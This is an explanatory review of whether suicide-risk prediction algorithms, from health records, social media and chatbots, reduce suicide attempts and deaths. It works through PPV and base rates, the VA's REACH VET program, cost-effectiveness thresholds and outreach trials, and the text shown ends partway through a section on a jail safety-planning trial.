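# Do algorithms that detect suicide risk reduce suicide attempts and deaths?

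## The steps between a risk score and a prevented suicide

Suicide risk algorithms estimate how likely a person is to attempt suicide, or to die by suicide, within a set period (for example, the next 90 days). They use data that an organization already holds, such as medical records and insurance claims in a health system, posts on a social network, or conversations with a chatbot. When the estimate passes a threshold, the algorithm issues a flag, which notifies a clinician, moderator or other responder that the person may be at risk.

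Researchers have built many suicide risk models and know a fair amount about how well they sort people by risk. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and found that only 14 had been tested on data other than those used to develop them. The review excluded studies of whether using a model changes what happens to patients. Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, gave the scarcity of such studies as a reason for running a trial at three US health systems.

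The response to a flag depends on who runs the system. In health systems, the flag usually appears in the electronic record and prompts the clinician to ask the patient about suicide. Clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) review the care of veterans on a monthly list and contact them. For the armed forces, researchers have built models from personnel and medical records to identify service members, such as those leaving a psychiatric ward, who may need closer follow-up. Social media companies send flagged posts to human moderators, who can show the user a crisis line or request a wellness check, in which police or other responders visit the person to see whether they are safe. Schools buy software that scans what students write on school accounts and alerts a counselor or administrator. Most chatbots that detect a crisis display a hotline number, and a few also alert a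 human clinician.

In the United States, 48,824 people died by suicide in 2024, and two counts for 2025 are close to that total. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional count of 48,789 for 2025, based on death records received by May 10, 2026. A later count, in *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) from the health policy research organization KFF, is nearly 250 deaths higher than the 2024 total.

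Suicidal thoughts and attempts are far more common than suicide deaths. The figures below come from the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health by SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and substance use.

| Reported for the past year, 2025 | Adults (18 and over) | Ages 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious thoughts of suicide | 13.9 million (5.3%) | 2.6 million (10.3%) |
| Made a suicide plan | 4.9 million (1.8%) | 1.3 million (5.1%) |
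| Attempted suicide | 2.3 million (0.9%) | 738,000 (2.9%) |

By our calculation, for every person who died by suicide that year, about 60 people reported an attempt and about 340 reported serious thoughts of suicide. The survey covers only civilians living outside institutions, so it misses active-duty service members and people in jail, two groups for whom researchers have built algorithms.

The main reason to look for suicide risk in medical records is that people at risk are much more likely to have contact with health care in general than with mental health care. SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026) reports that 50.3% of adults with serious thoughts of suicide had received any mental health treatment in the past year. Stumbo and colleagues cite a study across eight health systems in which more than 83% of people who died by suicide,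 and more than 92% of those who attempted it, had made a health care visit in the previous 12 months.

### The chain, and one patient's way through it

Nine steps lie between an organization's data and a suicide attempt that does not happen:

1. Data: the organization collects information about the person.
2. Score: a model turns the data into an estimated risk.
3. Threshold: the organization chooses the score above which it will act.
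4. Flag: the system notifies someone that the person's score is above the threshold.
5. Human review: a clinician or other responder reads the flag and decides what to do.
6. Contact: the responder reaches the person.
7. Care received: the person gets something that could help, such as therapy or a safety plan (a short written list, made with a clinician, of steps and contacts for a suicidal crisis).
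8. Changed behavior: in a crisis, the person does something other than attempt suicide.
9. Recorded outcome: hospital or death records show whether an attempt or a death took place.

Suppose a 52-year-old patient, Ruth, sees a therapist for depression at a clinic like those in the trial that Stumbo and colleagues planned. Her record shows an emergency visit last spring, two medication changes and several missed appointments. The model uses these to estimate a 4% chance that she will attempt suicide within 90 days. The clinic's threshold is 3%, so a flag appears on the therapist's screen.

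Ruth has answered "not at all" to the question about thoughts of death or self-harm on the questionnaire that patients fill in before a visit. In usual care, the clinician might ask nothing more. But the model has flagged her, and the trial's designers expect clinicians to give flagged patients a fuller risk assessment, as if they had answered yes. The therapist does so, and Ruth tells her that she thinks about suicide most evenings. They write a safety plan, and Ruth starts weekly therapy. The model has no part in choosing the treatment. Patients and clinicians had worried that risk scores might lead to coercive care. In the sixth week, on a very bad night, Ruth follows the plan and phones her sister. The records contain no suicide attempt in the 90 days after the visit.

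Now suppose one step fails. The therapist might be running late and close the notice without reading it, or she might ask Ruth and drop the matter when Ruth denies everything. Ruth might accept therapy but face a four-month wait, or get all the care on offer without it helping. In each case, Ruth attempts suicide in the sixth week. An evaluator who later compares the flags with the attempts will count her high score as a correct prediction, even though it did not help her.

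If the safety plan prevents Ruth's attempt, the same evaluator counts her flag as a false alarm. If a program prevented every attempt among the people it flagged, all its flags would look like false alarms. Accuracy figures from records that predate any use of the scores avoid this problem, but for the same reason they don't measure the benefit of acting on the scores.

The steps before the flag can also fail unnoticed. If Ruth's emergency visit took place at a hospital outside the system, her record may lack it, and her score may fall below the threshold. The clinic would then miss her, but the published accuracy figure would not change. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that some models relied on information that would not be available when the model is used. For 41% of the models and validations, they could not tell when in a patient's care the score was supposed to be calculated.

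A low threshold for flagging patients produces more alerts than clinicians can follow up, and clinicians who see too many start to ignore them, but a higher threshold misses more of the people who will go on to attempt suicide. None of the studies reviewed in *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents* examined the burden of alerts on staff. The review suggests reporting how a model performs at a fixed alert rate, such as one patient in 20.

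The same problem has occurred outside psychiatry. A genetic test can identify patients in whom the immune-suppressing drug azathioprine is likely to cause a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. *Evaluating Information Technology-enabled Precision Prevention Initiatives in Health and Care* cites a clinical trial in which the test helped less than expected because clinicians often did not change the prescription when they saw the result.

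Many people can be lost between the steps of care even when nobody doubts their risk. *Community Aftercare Linkage and Acute Clinical Outcomes* followed 975 people who left hospital after a suicide attempt. Of these, 530 accepted case management from the hospital, and 213 (22% of the 975, by our calculation) then registered with a community service. People flagged by an algorithm are lost in the same way. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) studied a mental health chatbot whose screening program caught all 58 test dialogues with active suicidal thoughts. Yet clinicians reached only 73 of the 172 participants who set off an alert, and 15 completed a safety plan.

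### Measuring the model

Most of the numbers in this field are classifier metrics, which measure how well a model separates people who will have the event from those who will not. The table shows 1,000 invented patients, 10 of whom attempt suicide within 90 days, so the base rate (how common the event is in the whole group) is 1%. The model flags 50 of the 1,000 patients.

| | Attempt within 90 days | No attempt within 90 days | Total |
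|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people who have the event whom the model flagged beforehand, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Specificity is the share of people without the event whom the model did not flag, here 946 of 990, or about 96%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the event within the stated period, here 6 of 50, or 12%. Despite the high specificity, 44 of the 50 flagged people do not attempt suicide in that period, mainly because attempts are rare.

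The AUC, which many papers call the C-statistic or C-index, is the chance that the model scores a random person who has the event above a random person who does not. Pairing each of the 10 people who attempt suicide with each of the 990 who do not gives 9,900 pairs. If the person who attempts has the higher score in 8,415 of them, the AUC is 0.85. Random scores would give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging patients, so two clinics could run the same model with the same AUC while one flags five patients a week and the other 500.

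Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that models tested on new data had a median discrimination, or ability to rank people by risk, of 0.81 (range 0.60 to 0.86), which they judged comparable to prediction models for heart and lung disease. They take this as evidence against the view that suicide risk is simply unpredictable, and that seems right for ranking. They also rated all 167 studies that developed models at high risk of bias.

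Thresholds depend on calibration, the agreement between the risk a model predicts and the rate at which events occur, but developers had checked it for only 15 of the 167 models in their review. Ruth's clinic acts at a predicted risk of 3%, which makes sense only if about 3 in 100 people with that score attempt suicide. In one of the better-tested sets of models, the models for suicide death overestimated the risk two- to fourfold among people with the very highest scores.

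### Measuring the program

Besides classifier metrics, which describe the model, three other kinds of measure describe what happens around it. The trial planned by Stumbo and colleagues has an example of each. Their model has an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86, depending on the version, and its developers used data from about 20 million visits by three million patients.

The trial will record process measures, which count what a program did, including how many patients complete a risk assessment and how many get a safety plan. These measures are easy to collect and show which step fails, but a clinic can write a plan for every flagged patient without making any of them safer.

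A surrogate outcome is measured in place of the outcome of interest because it is easier to measure. Attendance is one example, and the trial will track whether patients stay in psychotherapy without a gap of more than 90 days. Suicidal thoughts, which questionnaires can measure, are another. Both are plausibly connected to suicide attempts, but neither is a reliable substitute for counting them. By our calculation from the SAMHSA figures, about six adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in 2025 for each one who reported an attempt. A program could therefore reduce suicidal thoughts among people who would never have acted on them without reducing the number of attempts.

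The outcome here is whether the person attempted suicide or died by suicide. The trial's main measure is the number of fatal and non-fatal attempts per 1,000 visits, within 90 and 180 days of a visit. Even this count means little without an estimate of the counterfactual, what would have happened to the same people without the program, because Ruth might have phoned her sister anyway.

Researchers do not always distinguish these measures in their wording. *Suicide Risk Screening in Jails*, a plan to test the same family of models on about 6,000 people booked into two jails, defines "an effective screening tool" as a model with an AUC of at least 0.75 and a PPV above the base rate. Both conditions measure detection, so a model could meet them even if no officer or nurse acted on its flags.

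The trial will identify non-fatal attempts from diagnosis codes, so it will count one only if the person sought care and the clinician recorded the injury as intentional. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues point out in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* that many attempts never reach a hospital and so are missing from their national count. In a 2023 survey they cite, 9% of US high school students reported an attempt in the previous year, and 2% reported one that needed treatment by a doctor or nurse.

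## Why rare deaths limit what an accurate model can do

A model's PPV depends on the base rate as well as on how well the model ranks people. In the invented group of 1,000 patients above, 1% attempted suicide within 90 days, and the PPV was 12%. Deaths by suicide are much rarer. If the same model were used to predict an event that happens to one patient in 30,000, with the same sensitivity (60%) and specificity (about 96%), the PPV would fall to 0.045%, so about one flagged patient in 2,200 would have the event.

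### Deriving the PPV

Take a group of N people and call the base rate b. The model correctly flags sensitivity × N × b people and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × N × (1 − b). Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the PPV, and N cancels out:

PPV = (sensitivity × b) ÷ [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]

The expression in square brackets is simply the share of the whole group that the model flags, so a shorter version is:

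PPV = sensitivity × base rate ÷ share flagged

For the 1,000 invented patients, that is 60% × 1% ÷ 5%, or 12%.

Suppose a health system has one million patients, and 40 in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, which is about the rate among veterans who use VA health care. That makes 400 deaths a year, or about 33 a month. Each month an algorithm flags the 1,000 patients (0.1%) with the highest scores. If 1.9% of the month's suicides occur among them, that is about 0.6 deaths a month, and in roughly half of months none of the flagged patients would die by suicide. The positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.063%, meaning that about one in 1,600 flagged patients would die by suicide that month.

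The model in this example ranks patients fairly well. Its specificity is 99.9%, and the patients it flags die by suicide at 19 times the average rate. But even a perfect model that flagged 1,000 patients would have a PPV of 3.3%, because only 33 patients die by suicide that month.

### The accuracy of the veterans' model

The example is a scaled-down version of REACH VET, the VA's suicide prevention program, which each month flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest estimated risk of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, recalculated the scores of all VA patients at the start of five months in 2018 and checked who died by suicide in the next 30 days.

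In an average month, 179 of 6.28 million patients died by suicide. The model flagged 6,276 patients, of whom 3.4 died by suicide, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.054% (95% confidence interval 0.034% to 0.087%). Flagged patients were 19 times as likely to die by suicide as the others, but 98.1% of the deaths were among patients the model had not flagged. Harris and colleagues put the highest possible PPV at about 2.8%, because even a list of about 6,300 patients that included everyone who died would contain only about 180 deaths each month.

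VA staff were already acting on the flags in 2018, which may have lowered the PPV. Harris and colleagues think this effect was minimal, because an earlier evaluation of the program found no reduction in suicide deaths.

The model's results were much better when they covered suicide attempts as well as deaths. The PPV rose to 5.2%, and the share of events missed fell to 85.5%. By our calculation, the PPV was about 96 times as high because attempts and deaths together were 12.5 times as common as deaths alone, and the model's sensitivity was 7.6 times as high (14.5% against 1.9%). The model's inputs include past suicide attempts, which probably helps it find people who will attempt suicide again.

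One way to raise the base rate is to look within a group at higher risk. Harris and colleagues did this for veterans who had used the VA's services for people in jail, in court or leaving prison. These veterans were 0.8% of VA patients but 11.8% of the patients the model flagged, although the model has no input for legal involvement. The PPV for death was 0.1%, and the model missed 82.4% of the deaths. It caught a larger share of deaths than among all patients, mainly because it flagged a larger share of the group (1.5%, by our calculation). With only 3.4 deaths a month in the group, the true share missed could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

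The same team then retrained the model on 2021 data to predict attempts and deaths together (Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris, 2025, *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*). Of the legally involved veterans the retrained model flagged, 11.7% attempted suicide or died by suicide within 30 days. The figure was 12.4% for a version trained only on legally involved veterans, which missed 52.7% of attempts and deaths. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance. The team tested each model on its own training data, so both would probably do worse on new patients. Fewer than 10 of the flagged veterans died by suicide each month.

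### The ceiling on benefit

A program can only prevent deaths among the people it flags. In the system with one million patients, care that worked perfectly and reached every flagged patient would prevent about 7.6 deaths a year out of 400. More generally:

Share of deaths prevented = sensitivity × share of flagged people who receive the care × reduction in risk among those who receive it

Real care reduces risk by much less than 100%. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) used estimates from pooled trials, in which keeping in touch with patients by phone, postcard or home visit reduced suicide attempts by 17%, and cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy, reduced them by 53%. If each reduced deaths by the same percentage as attempts and reached everyone flagged, we calculate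 that follow-up contact would prevent 1.3 of the 400 deaths a year and CBT would prevent 4. The VA's monthly list included about 41 of the roughly 2,150 VA patients who died by suicide each year, and on the same assumptions follow-up contact would prevent seven of those 41 deaths.

A health system can change these figures by following patients for longer, lowering the threshold for flagging them or counting attempts. The table gives our calculations for one million patients. The ceiling is the share of events that perfect care for every flagged patient would prevent.

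| Flagged group and event | People flagged | Events among all patients | Events among flagged patients | PPV | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1%, death within 30 days | 1,000 | 33 | 0.6 | 0.06% | 1.9% |
| Top 0.1%, death within a year | 1,000 | 400 | 7.6 | 0.76% | 1.9% |
| Top 5%, death within 30 days | 50,000 | 33 | 8.7 | 0.02% | 26% |
| Top 0.1%, attempt or death within 30 days | 1,000 | 356 | 52 | 5.2% | 14.5% |

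A longer follow-up raises the PPV because more deaths have time to occur. The one-year row assumes that flagged patients keep dying at 19 times the average rate, which is probably too high, since a recent hospital stay predicts risk less well as the months pass. The ceiling stays at 1.9% because the list contains the same people. If the system makes a new list every month and the care protects people for a year, the ceiling rises with the number of different people who have been on it.

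A lower threshold raises the maximum number of deaths the model could help prevent but reduces the PPV. Ross and colleagues report that a model developed for the VA had a sensitivity of 26% at a specificity of 95%, so it flagged about one patient in 20. If that sensitivity holds for deaths within a month, the flagged group would include nearly nine of the 33 people who die, compared with fewer than one at the higher threshold.

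Lowering the threshold takes more staff time. Ross and colleagues assumed that every flagged patient would need a 15-minute appointment. That amounts to 250 hours of clinicians' time for 1,000 patients and 12,500 hours for 50,000, or a month's work for nearly 80 full-time clinicians. Follow-up calls to the 50,000 patients would add another 62,000 hours over six months, at 3.7 calls of 20 minutes each per patient. Many patients would stay on the list from one month to the next and need less time after the first appointment. Still, the lower threshold requires about 3.6 times as much appointment time for each death that occurs among flagged patients.

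Counting attempts raises both the PPV and the ceiling, but the 14.5% ceiling almost entirely reflects non-fatal attempts. The ceiling for deaths is still 1.9%. Preventing attempts is worthwhile in itself, but a program that prevents 5% of attempts may not prevent 5% of deaths, because many of the people who die are not on the list.

### Number needed to screen

Some researchers report the number needed to screen, which is 1 divided by the PPV. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, ran a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for 296 days without showing clinicians the scores. It scored 77,973 adults at the start of hospital stays, emergency visits and outpatient surgery. In the group with the highest scores, the number needed to screen was 271 for a suicide attempt within 30 days of discharge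 (a PPV of about 0.4%) and 23 for a visit for suicidal thoughts (about 4.3%). The team did not try to predict deaths because it lacked cause-of-death data for the whole medical center.

The figure of 271 means that one in 271 flagged patients attempts suicide. It doesn't show whether anyone can prevent that attempt. *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide* (2022), the registry entry for a later trial of the model, wrongly defines the number needed to screen as the number of people who must be tested to prevent one outcome. If follow-up contact reduced attempts by 17%, we calculate that a hospital would have to provide it to about 1,600 flagged patients to prevent one attempt.

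Walsh and colleagues compare their figure of 271 with the 418 people doctors had to screen for abnormal blood fats to prevent one cardiac death. The comparison unfairly favors the suicide model because only the 418 figure reflects how well treatment works.

Walsh and colleagues' data better support using low scores to save time. In settings where staff did not already screen everyone for suicide risk, the model gave its lowest scores at 23,589 visits, and only two of these preceded a recorded attempt. They estimate that replacing a one-minute face-to-face screening with the model for the lowest-risk group would save clinicians 50 hours a month.

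### The case against prediction

The argument about rare events is older than machine learning. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide as an example of the limits on predicting any infrequent event. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) reported on 4,800 people admitted consecutively to a VA psychiatric ward and assessed on most of the known predictors. Many predictors correlated with later suicide or suicide attempts, but every effort to identify the specific individuals failed. *The Prediction of Suicide* (1984) attributed the excess of false positives to the statistics of rare events, but said clinicians could still recognize and treat people at increased risk.

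Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, applied the argument to models that use medical records. They reviewed 17 models and simulated their use in health systems. Most classified people well overall, but most had a PPV below 1% for death by suicide. Belsher and colleagues suggested that this might rule out any practical use.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) were firmer in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, which covers 53 studies with 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. They concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than older questionnaires and checklists.

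Many researchers compare a group who harmed themselves with a similar number who did not, which sets the base rate near 50% and inflates the PPV. In one study in the review, 47% of 600 children seen in emergency departments had harmed themselves, and the PPV was 90%. We calculate that the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 10% in a group where 1% of children harmed themselves.

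Spittal and colleagues also calculated how one algorithm would perform in different groups. They assumed a positive likelihood ratio of 10, slightly above the highest average in their review. This ratio is sensitivity divided by 1 minus specificity. Multiplying a group's odds of the event by it gives the odds among the people flagged.

| Group and event within a year | Base rate | PPV at a likelihood ratio of 10 |
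|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| People discharged after hospital treatment for self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
| People discharged after hospital treatment for self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Spittal and colleagues recommend that everyone whom hospitals have treated for self-harm receive an assessment of their needs, treatment for the risk factors that can be changed, and aftercare of proven benefit, whatever their score. They recommend this even though the last two rows might seem to favor prediction in this group. If the health system can afford it, this care would also reach the people an algorithm misses.

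### The case for cheap care

Researchers who develop the models reply that the PPV a model needs depends on how it will be used. In a commentary cited by Ross and colleagues, their co-author Ronald Kessler of Harvard Medical School argued that the value of a prediction depends on its accuracy, how serious the event is and how well the available care works. Simon, Shortreed and Coley (2019) also addressed the question in a letter to the journal that published the review by Belsher and colleagues. Doctors routinely treat people who have a low risk of a serious outcome. US guidelines, for example, recommend anticoagulant drugs for patients with an irregular heartbeat whose risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2% a year.

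Ross and colleagues estimated how accurate a suicide model must be to justify its cost. They simulated US adults in primary care over their lifetimes and compared usual care with two programs for flagged patients, CBT and a safety plan with follow-up calls. They called a program cost-effective if it cost the health care sector no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in good health.

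| | Safety plan and calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Health care cost per patient per year | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed reduction in attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Lowest sensitivity needed, at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| Lowest PPV needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Lowest PPV needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

By this standard, the VA model with a sensitivity of 26% is accurate enough for calls but not for CBT. A model from several US health systems, with a sensitivity of 48%, is accurate enough for both.

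Ross and colleagues calculated their two thresholds for deaths from risk over a year, whereas the PPV of 0.054% that Harris and colleagues measured covers only 30 days. If flagged veterans went on dying at the same rate, we calculate that the group would pass 0.07% after about six weeks and 0.15% in less than three months. The PPV of REACH VET is therefore a weak reason to reject the program, provided that the care is cheap and does no harm. The missed deaths are a stronger objection, because a program can be good value for each patient it treats and still leave the total number of deaths almost unchanged.

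The simulation by Ross and colleagues shows the same limit. Using a model with 95% specificity and 25% sensitivity, follow-up calls lowered the simulated suicide rate from 15.3 to 14.8 deaths per 100,000 people a year, and CBT lowered it to 13.8.

Whether the thresholds are right depends mostly on how well the care works. Ross and colleagues assumed that the same share of attempts is always fatal, so they applied the reduction in attempts to deaths too. Most of their evidence comes from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. At the time, there was no evidence for outpatients flagged by a model. If the calls worked half as well, the model would need a sensitivity of 34% instead of 17%. A stricter standard of $50,000 per healthy year would raise it to 57%. The simulation also leaves out the cost of training staff and building the model into clinical systems.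 Ross and colleagues concluded that their results justified pilot projects but not large-scale use of any particular model.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, add that a threshold should depend on the care it leads to. A clinic might offer a phone call at a low estimated risk but consider hospital admission only at a much higher one, and the threshold for admission might be higher still for a patient with strong family support. Fazel helped develop two of the tools the article defends, but he and Seyedsalehi say they know of no study of whether using any suicide model improves patients' outcomes.

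### Net benefit

They recommend judging a model by its net benefit, which puts correct flags and false alarms on one scale. The calculation starts from the lowest risk, p, at which a clinician would think a particular kind of care worth offering:

Net benefit = (correct flags ÷ N) − (false alarms ÷ N) × p ÷ (1 − p)

At a p of 3%, it is acceptable to offer the care to 32 people who do not need it in order to reach one who does, so each false alarm counts for about 1/32 of a correct flag. Among the 1,000 invented patients, the model correctly flagged 6 people and raised 44 false alarms, for a net benefit of 4.6 per 1,000. Flagging no one has a net benefit of zero. Offering the care to all 1,000 patients would reach all 10 people who attempt suicide, but its net benefit would be −20.6 because 990 others would be offered care they do not need.

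The result changes if the care is so cheap and harmless that a clinician would offer it at a risk of 0.3%. Offering it to everyone then has a higher net benefit than using the model (7.0 per 1,000 versus 5.9). Spittal and colleagues make a similar case for offering care to everyone treated in hospital for self-harm, whose risk is high enough to justify more than a phone call.

Net benefit does not measure whether the care works, because the clinician already assumes how well it works when choosing p. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had calculated net benefit for only seven of the 167 models in their review. Those seven came from two studies, and in both the researchers used the results to choose p instead of first deciding what balance of harms would be reasonable.

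### Forecasting attempts a week ahead

Another way to address the low PPV is to study people at very high risk and ask them often how they feel. In *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment, patient self-report*, a model combined patients' answers with other data to predict attempts in the month after an emergency department visit. Its AUC was 0.77, lower than that of many models built on medical records. Yet among the quarter of patients with the highest scores, 30.7% attempted suicide within the month, accounting for 64.8% of all attempts. By our calculation, about 12% of all the patients attempted suicide in that time, and this high base rate explains most of the high PPV.

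In September 2026 a Harvard team led by the psychologist Matthew Nock reported that it had forecast 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened, and 87% of a wider set of events that included hospital stays to prevent an attempt. FAS Current's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026), an article from the university's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, describes the study. The more than 600 participants were adults who had received psychiatric treatment in an emergency room and adolescents aged 12 to 19 who had been inpatients because of suicidal thoughts or behavior.

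After participants went home, an app offered them up to six surveys a day for three months, then one a day for three more. Three questions were about suicidal thoughts, such as how strong the urge was, and 17 were about moods. The team also used the time people took to open and finish each survey. Nearly 500 participants completed at least one full survey that included the mood questions. Agitation was a much stronger sign of risk than depression. Each additional point of agitation on a scale of 0 to 10 was associated with an 11% increase in the likelihood of an attempt.

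The 75% is a sensitivity, and FAS Current reports no false alarm rate, specificity or PPV. A system that raised an alarm for every participant every week would forecast 100% of attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 people took part for 26 weeks and made 100 attempts, and the system forecast 75 of them. With a specificity of 95%, it would also raise about 775 false alarms, for a PPV of 9%. With a specificity of 80%, it would raise about 3,100, for a PPV of 2%. A clinic would need to know how many alarms are likely to be false before deciding whether to respond to each one with a same-day call.

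The study also did not test prevention, which would have required a comparison group without the app's live alerts. The alerts let staff intervene when a participant reported a strong intent to die. If staff sent the participant to a hospital, the stay could count as a correctly forecast event.

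## What happens to people after they are flagged

A model's sensitivity limits how many suicide attempts and deaths a program can prevent. How close the program comes to that limit depends on how many flagged people receive care and how much the care lowers their risk. Researchers can measure both without an algorithm, and most of the evidence comes from people whom clinicians or researchers identified by asking questions in clinics, hospitals and jails. An exception is the evidence from outreach to veterans whom the VA's algorithm flags each month.

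### Outreach by online message

The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*) tested two low-intensity programs on 18,882 adult outpatients at four US health systems. All of them had reported on a routine depression questionnaire that they had thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of the past 14 days.

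The health systems' software randomly assigned these patients to one of three groups before anyone had contacted them. The trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, calls this a modified Zelen design. One group continued with usual care and was not contacted for the study. The other two received an invitation through the online patient portal, with up to two more rounds if they did not reply. This design tests whether a health system should offer a program to everyone it finds at risk, including people who do not want it.

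In the first program, care management, staff regularly assessed the patient's suicide risk, recommended follow-up care, encouraged the patient to attend and told the patient's own clinicians what they had recommended. The second program taught four skills online, with messages from a coach. The skills were mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, acting opposite to an urge, and paced breathing, all from dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), an intensive treatment that combines individual and group sessions. Both programs lasted up to 12 months and supplemented usual care.

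Over 18 months, 540 people harmed themselves, and 45 of them died. The hazard ratios in the table compare the rate of first self-harm in each program with the rate in usual care, so a ratio above 1 means more self-harm in the program. The confidence intervals are 97.5% instead of the usual 95% to allow for two comparisons.

| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
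| Harmed themselves within 18 months | 162 (3.10%) | 172 (3.27%) | 206 (3.92%) |
| Hazard ratio, all self-harm | 1 | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |
| Hazard ratio, self-harm leading to death or hospital admission | 1 | 1.03 (0.71 to 1.51) | 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91) |
| Hazard ratio, including injuries not originally coded as self-harm | 1 | 1.10 (0.92 to 1.33) | 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41) |

Care management did not reduce self-harm, and the confidence interval makes a reduction of more than 16% unlikely. Ross and colleagues assumed a 17% reduction from follow-up contact, but that figure came mostly from emergency department patients, so both estimates could be right for the patients studied.

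Skills training increased self-harm. By our calculation, about one more person harmed themselves for every 120 offered it. Simon and Shortreed (2021) discussed how this result could be wrong in *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, a talk given before the paper came out. One possibility was that people in contact with a coach might be more likely to seek care after harming themselves, or to tell a doctor that an injury was intentional, so their records would show more self-harm even if they did no more of it. The last two rows of the table test this. Both ratios for skills training stay above 1, but both intervals include 1, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the main result suggests. None of the three results shows any sign of benefit.

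#### Why the programs may have failed

Most people invited did not take part. About 45% never replied, and others declined. About 31% had any active contact with care management, and 39% with skills training. After nine months, 17% were still taking part in care management and 2% in skills training. If care management had halved the risk of the people who took part and had no effect on the rest, we calculate that the whole group's risk would have fallen by about 15%, which is just inside the trial's confidence interval.

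The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), a summary from the research program that supported the trial, compares people by how much they took part. In both programs, the risk of self-harm was lowest among those who declined the invitation and highest among those who started and stopped within three months. According to The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, a commentary on a mental health research blog, the trial's paper suggests that some patients found such a limited program unsatisfying and became more discouraged. Because patients were not randomly assigned to stay or leave, the pattern may also reflect people dropping out when their condition was getting worse.

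The low risk among people who declined also distorted the trial's safety checks. An ethics board had ruled that the interim analyses could not include the outcomes of anyone who actively refused a program. Nobody in usual care was offered a program, so the rule removed low-risk people only from the program groups, which made the programs look worse. When the last interim analysis in 2019 showed a possible increase in harm, the statisticians added back the people who had refused. The apparent increase fell below the warning threshold, and the safety board let enrollment continue. The final analysis, which counted everyone, still found an increase in the skills training group.

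Simon concluded from the results that staff need to know in real time how a patient is receiving their messages and should stop contacting anyone who finds them unhelpful. He and Shortreed also asked in their talk, "Did we skip a step?" Earlier trials of DBT and cognitive behavioral therapy had given intensive treatment to a few hundred motivated volunteers, while the outreach trial went straight to offering a much weaker version to thousands of people who had not volunteered.

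Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) quotes Simon and colleagues as saying that the results do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk. They concluded only that these two programs have no benefit over usual care in these health systems, especially when offered to everyone with frequent suicidal thoughts. In an editorial published with the trial, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon of Columbia University agreed that the findings do not support using the programs, but thought their delivery might have failed rather than the underlying therapies. The Mental Elf doubted that four skills taken from a full therapy and taught without in-person contact should be expected to work as the full therapy does.

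The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* (2022) adds that every patient in the trial already had access to specialty mental health care. The programs might do more for people without that access. Even so, the trial is a reason for caution about following an algorithm's flags with automated messages. Its patients had at least told a clinic about their suicidal thoughts, while people flagged from their records alone may not have told anyone and could be harder to engage.

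### Safety plans with follow-up calls

A safety plan takes one conversation, and the version with the best evidence adds follow-up phone calls. *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this version with people held in two US jails before trial. All had attempted suicide in the past month or had suicidal thoughts with some intent to act on them. The trial randomized 800 people and analyzed the 655 who were released into the community. Both groups received 12 months of monitoring and emergency referral after release, which is more than jails usually provide. In jail, people in one group also wrote a safety plan with a clinician, who aimed to call them four times over the next six months.

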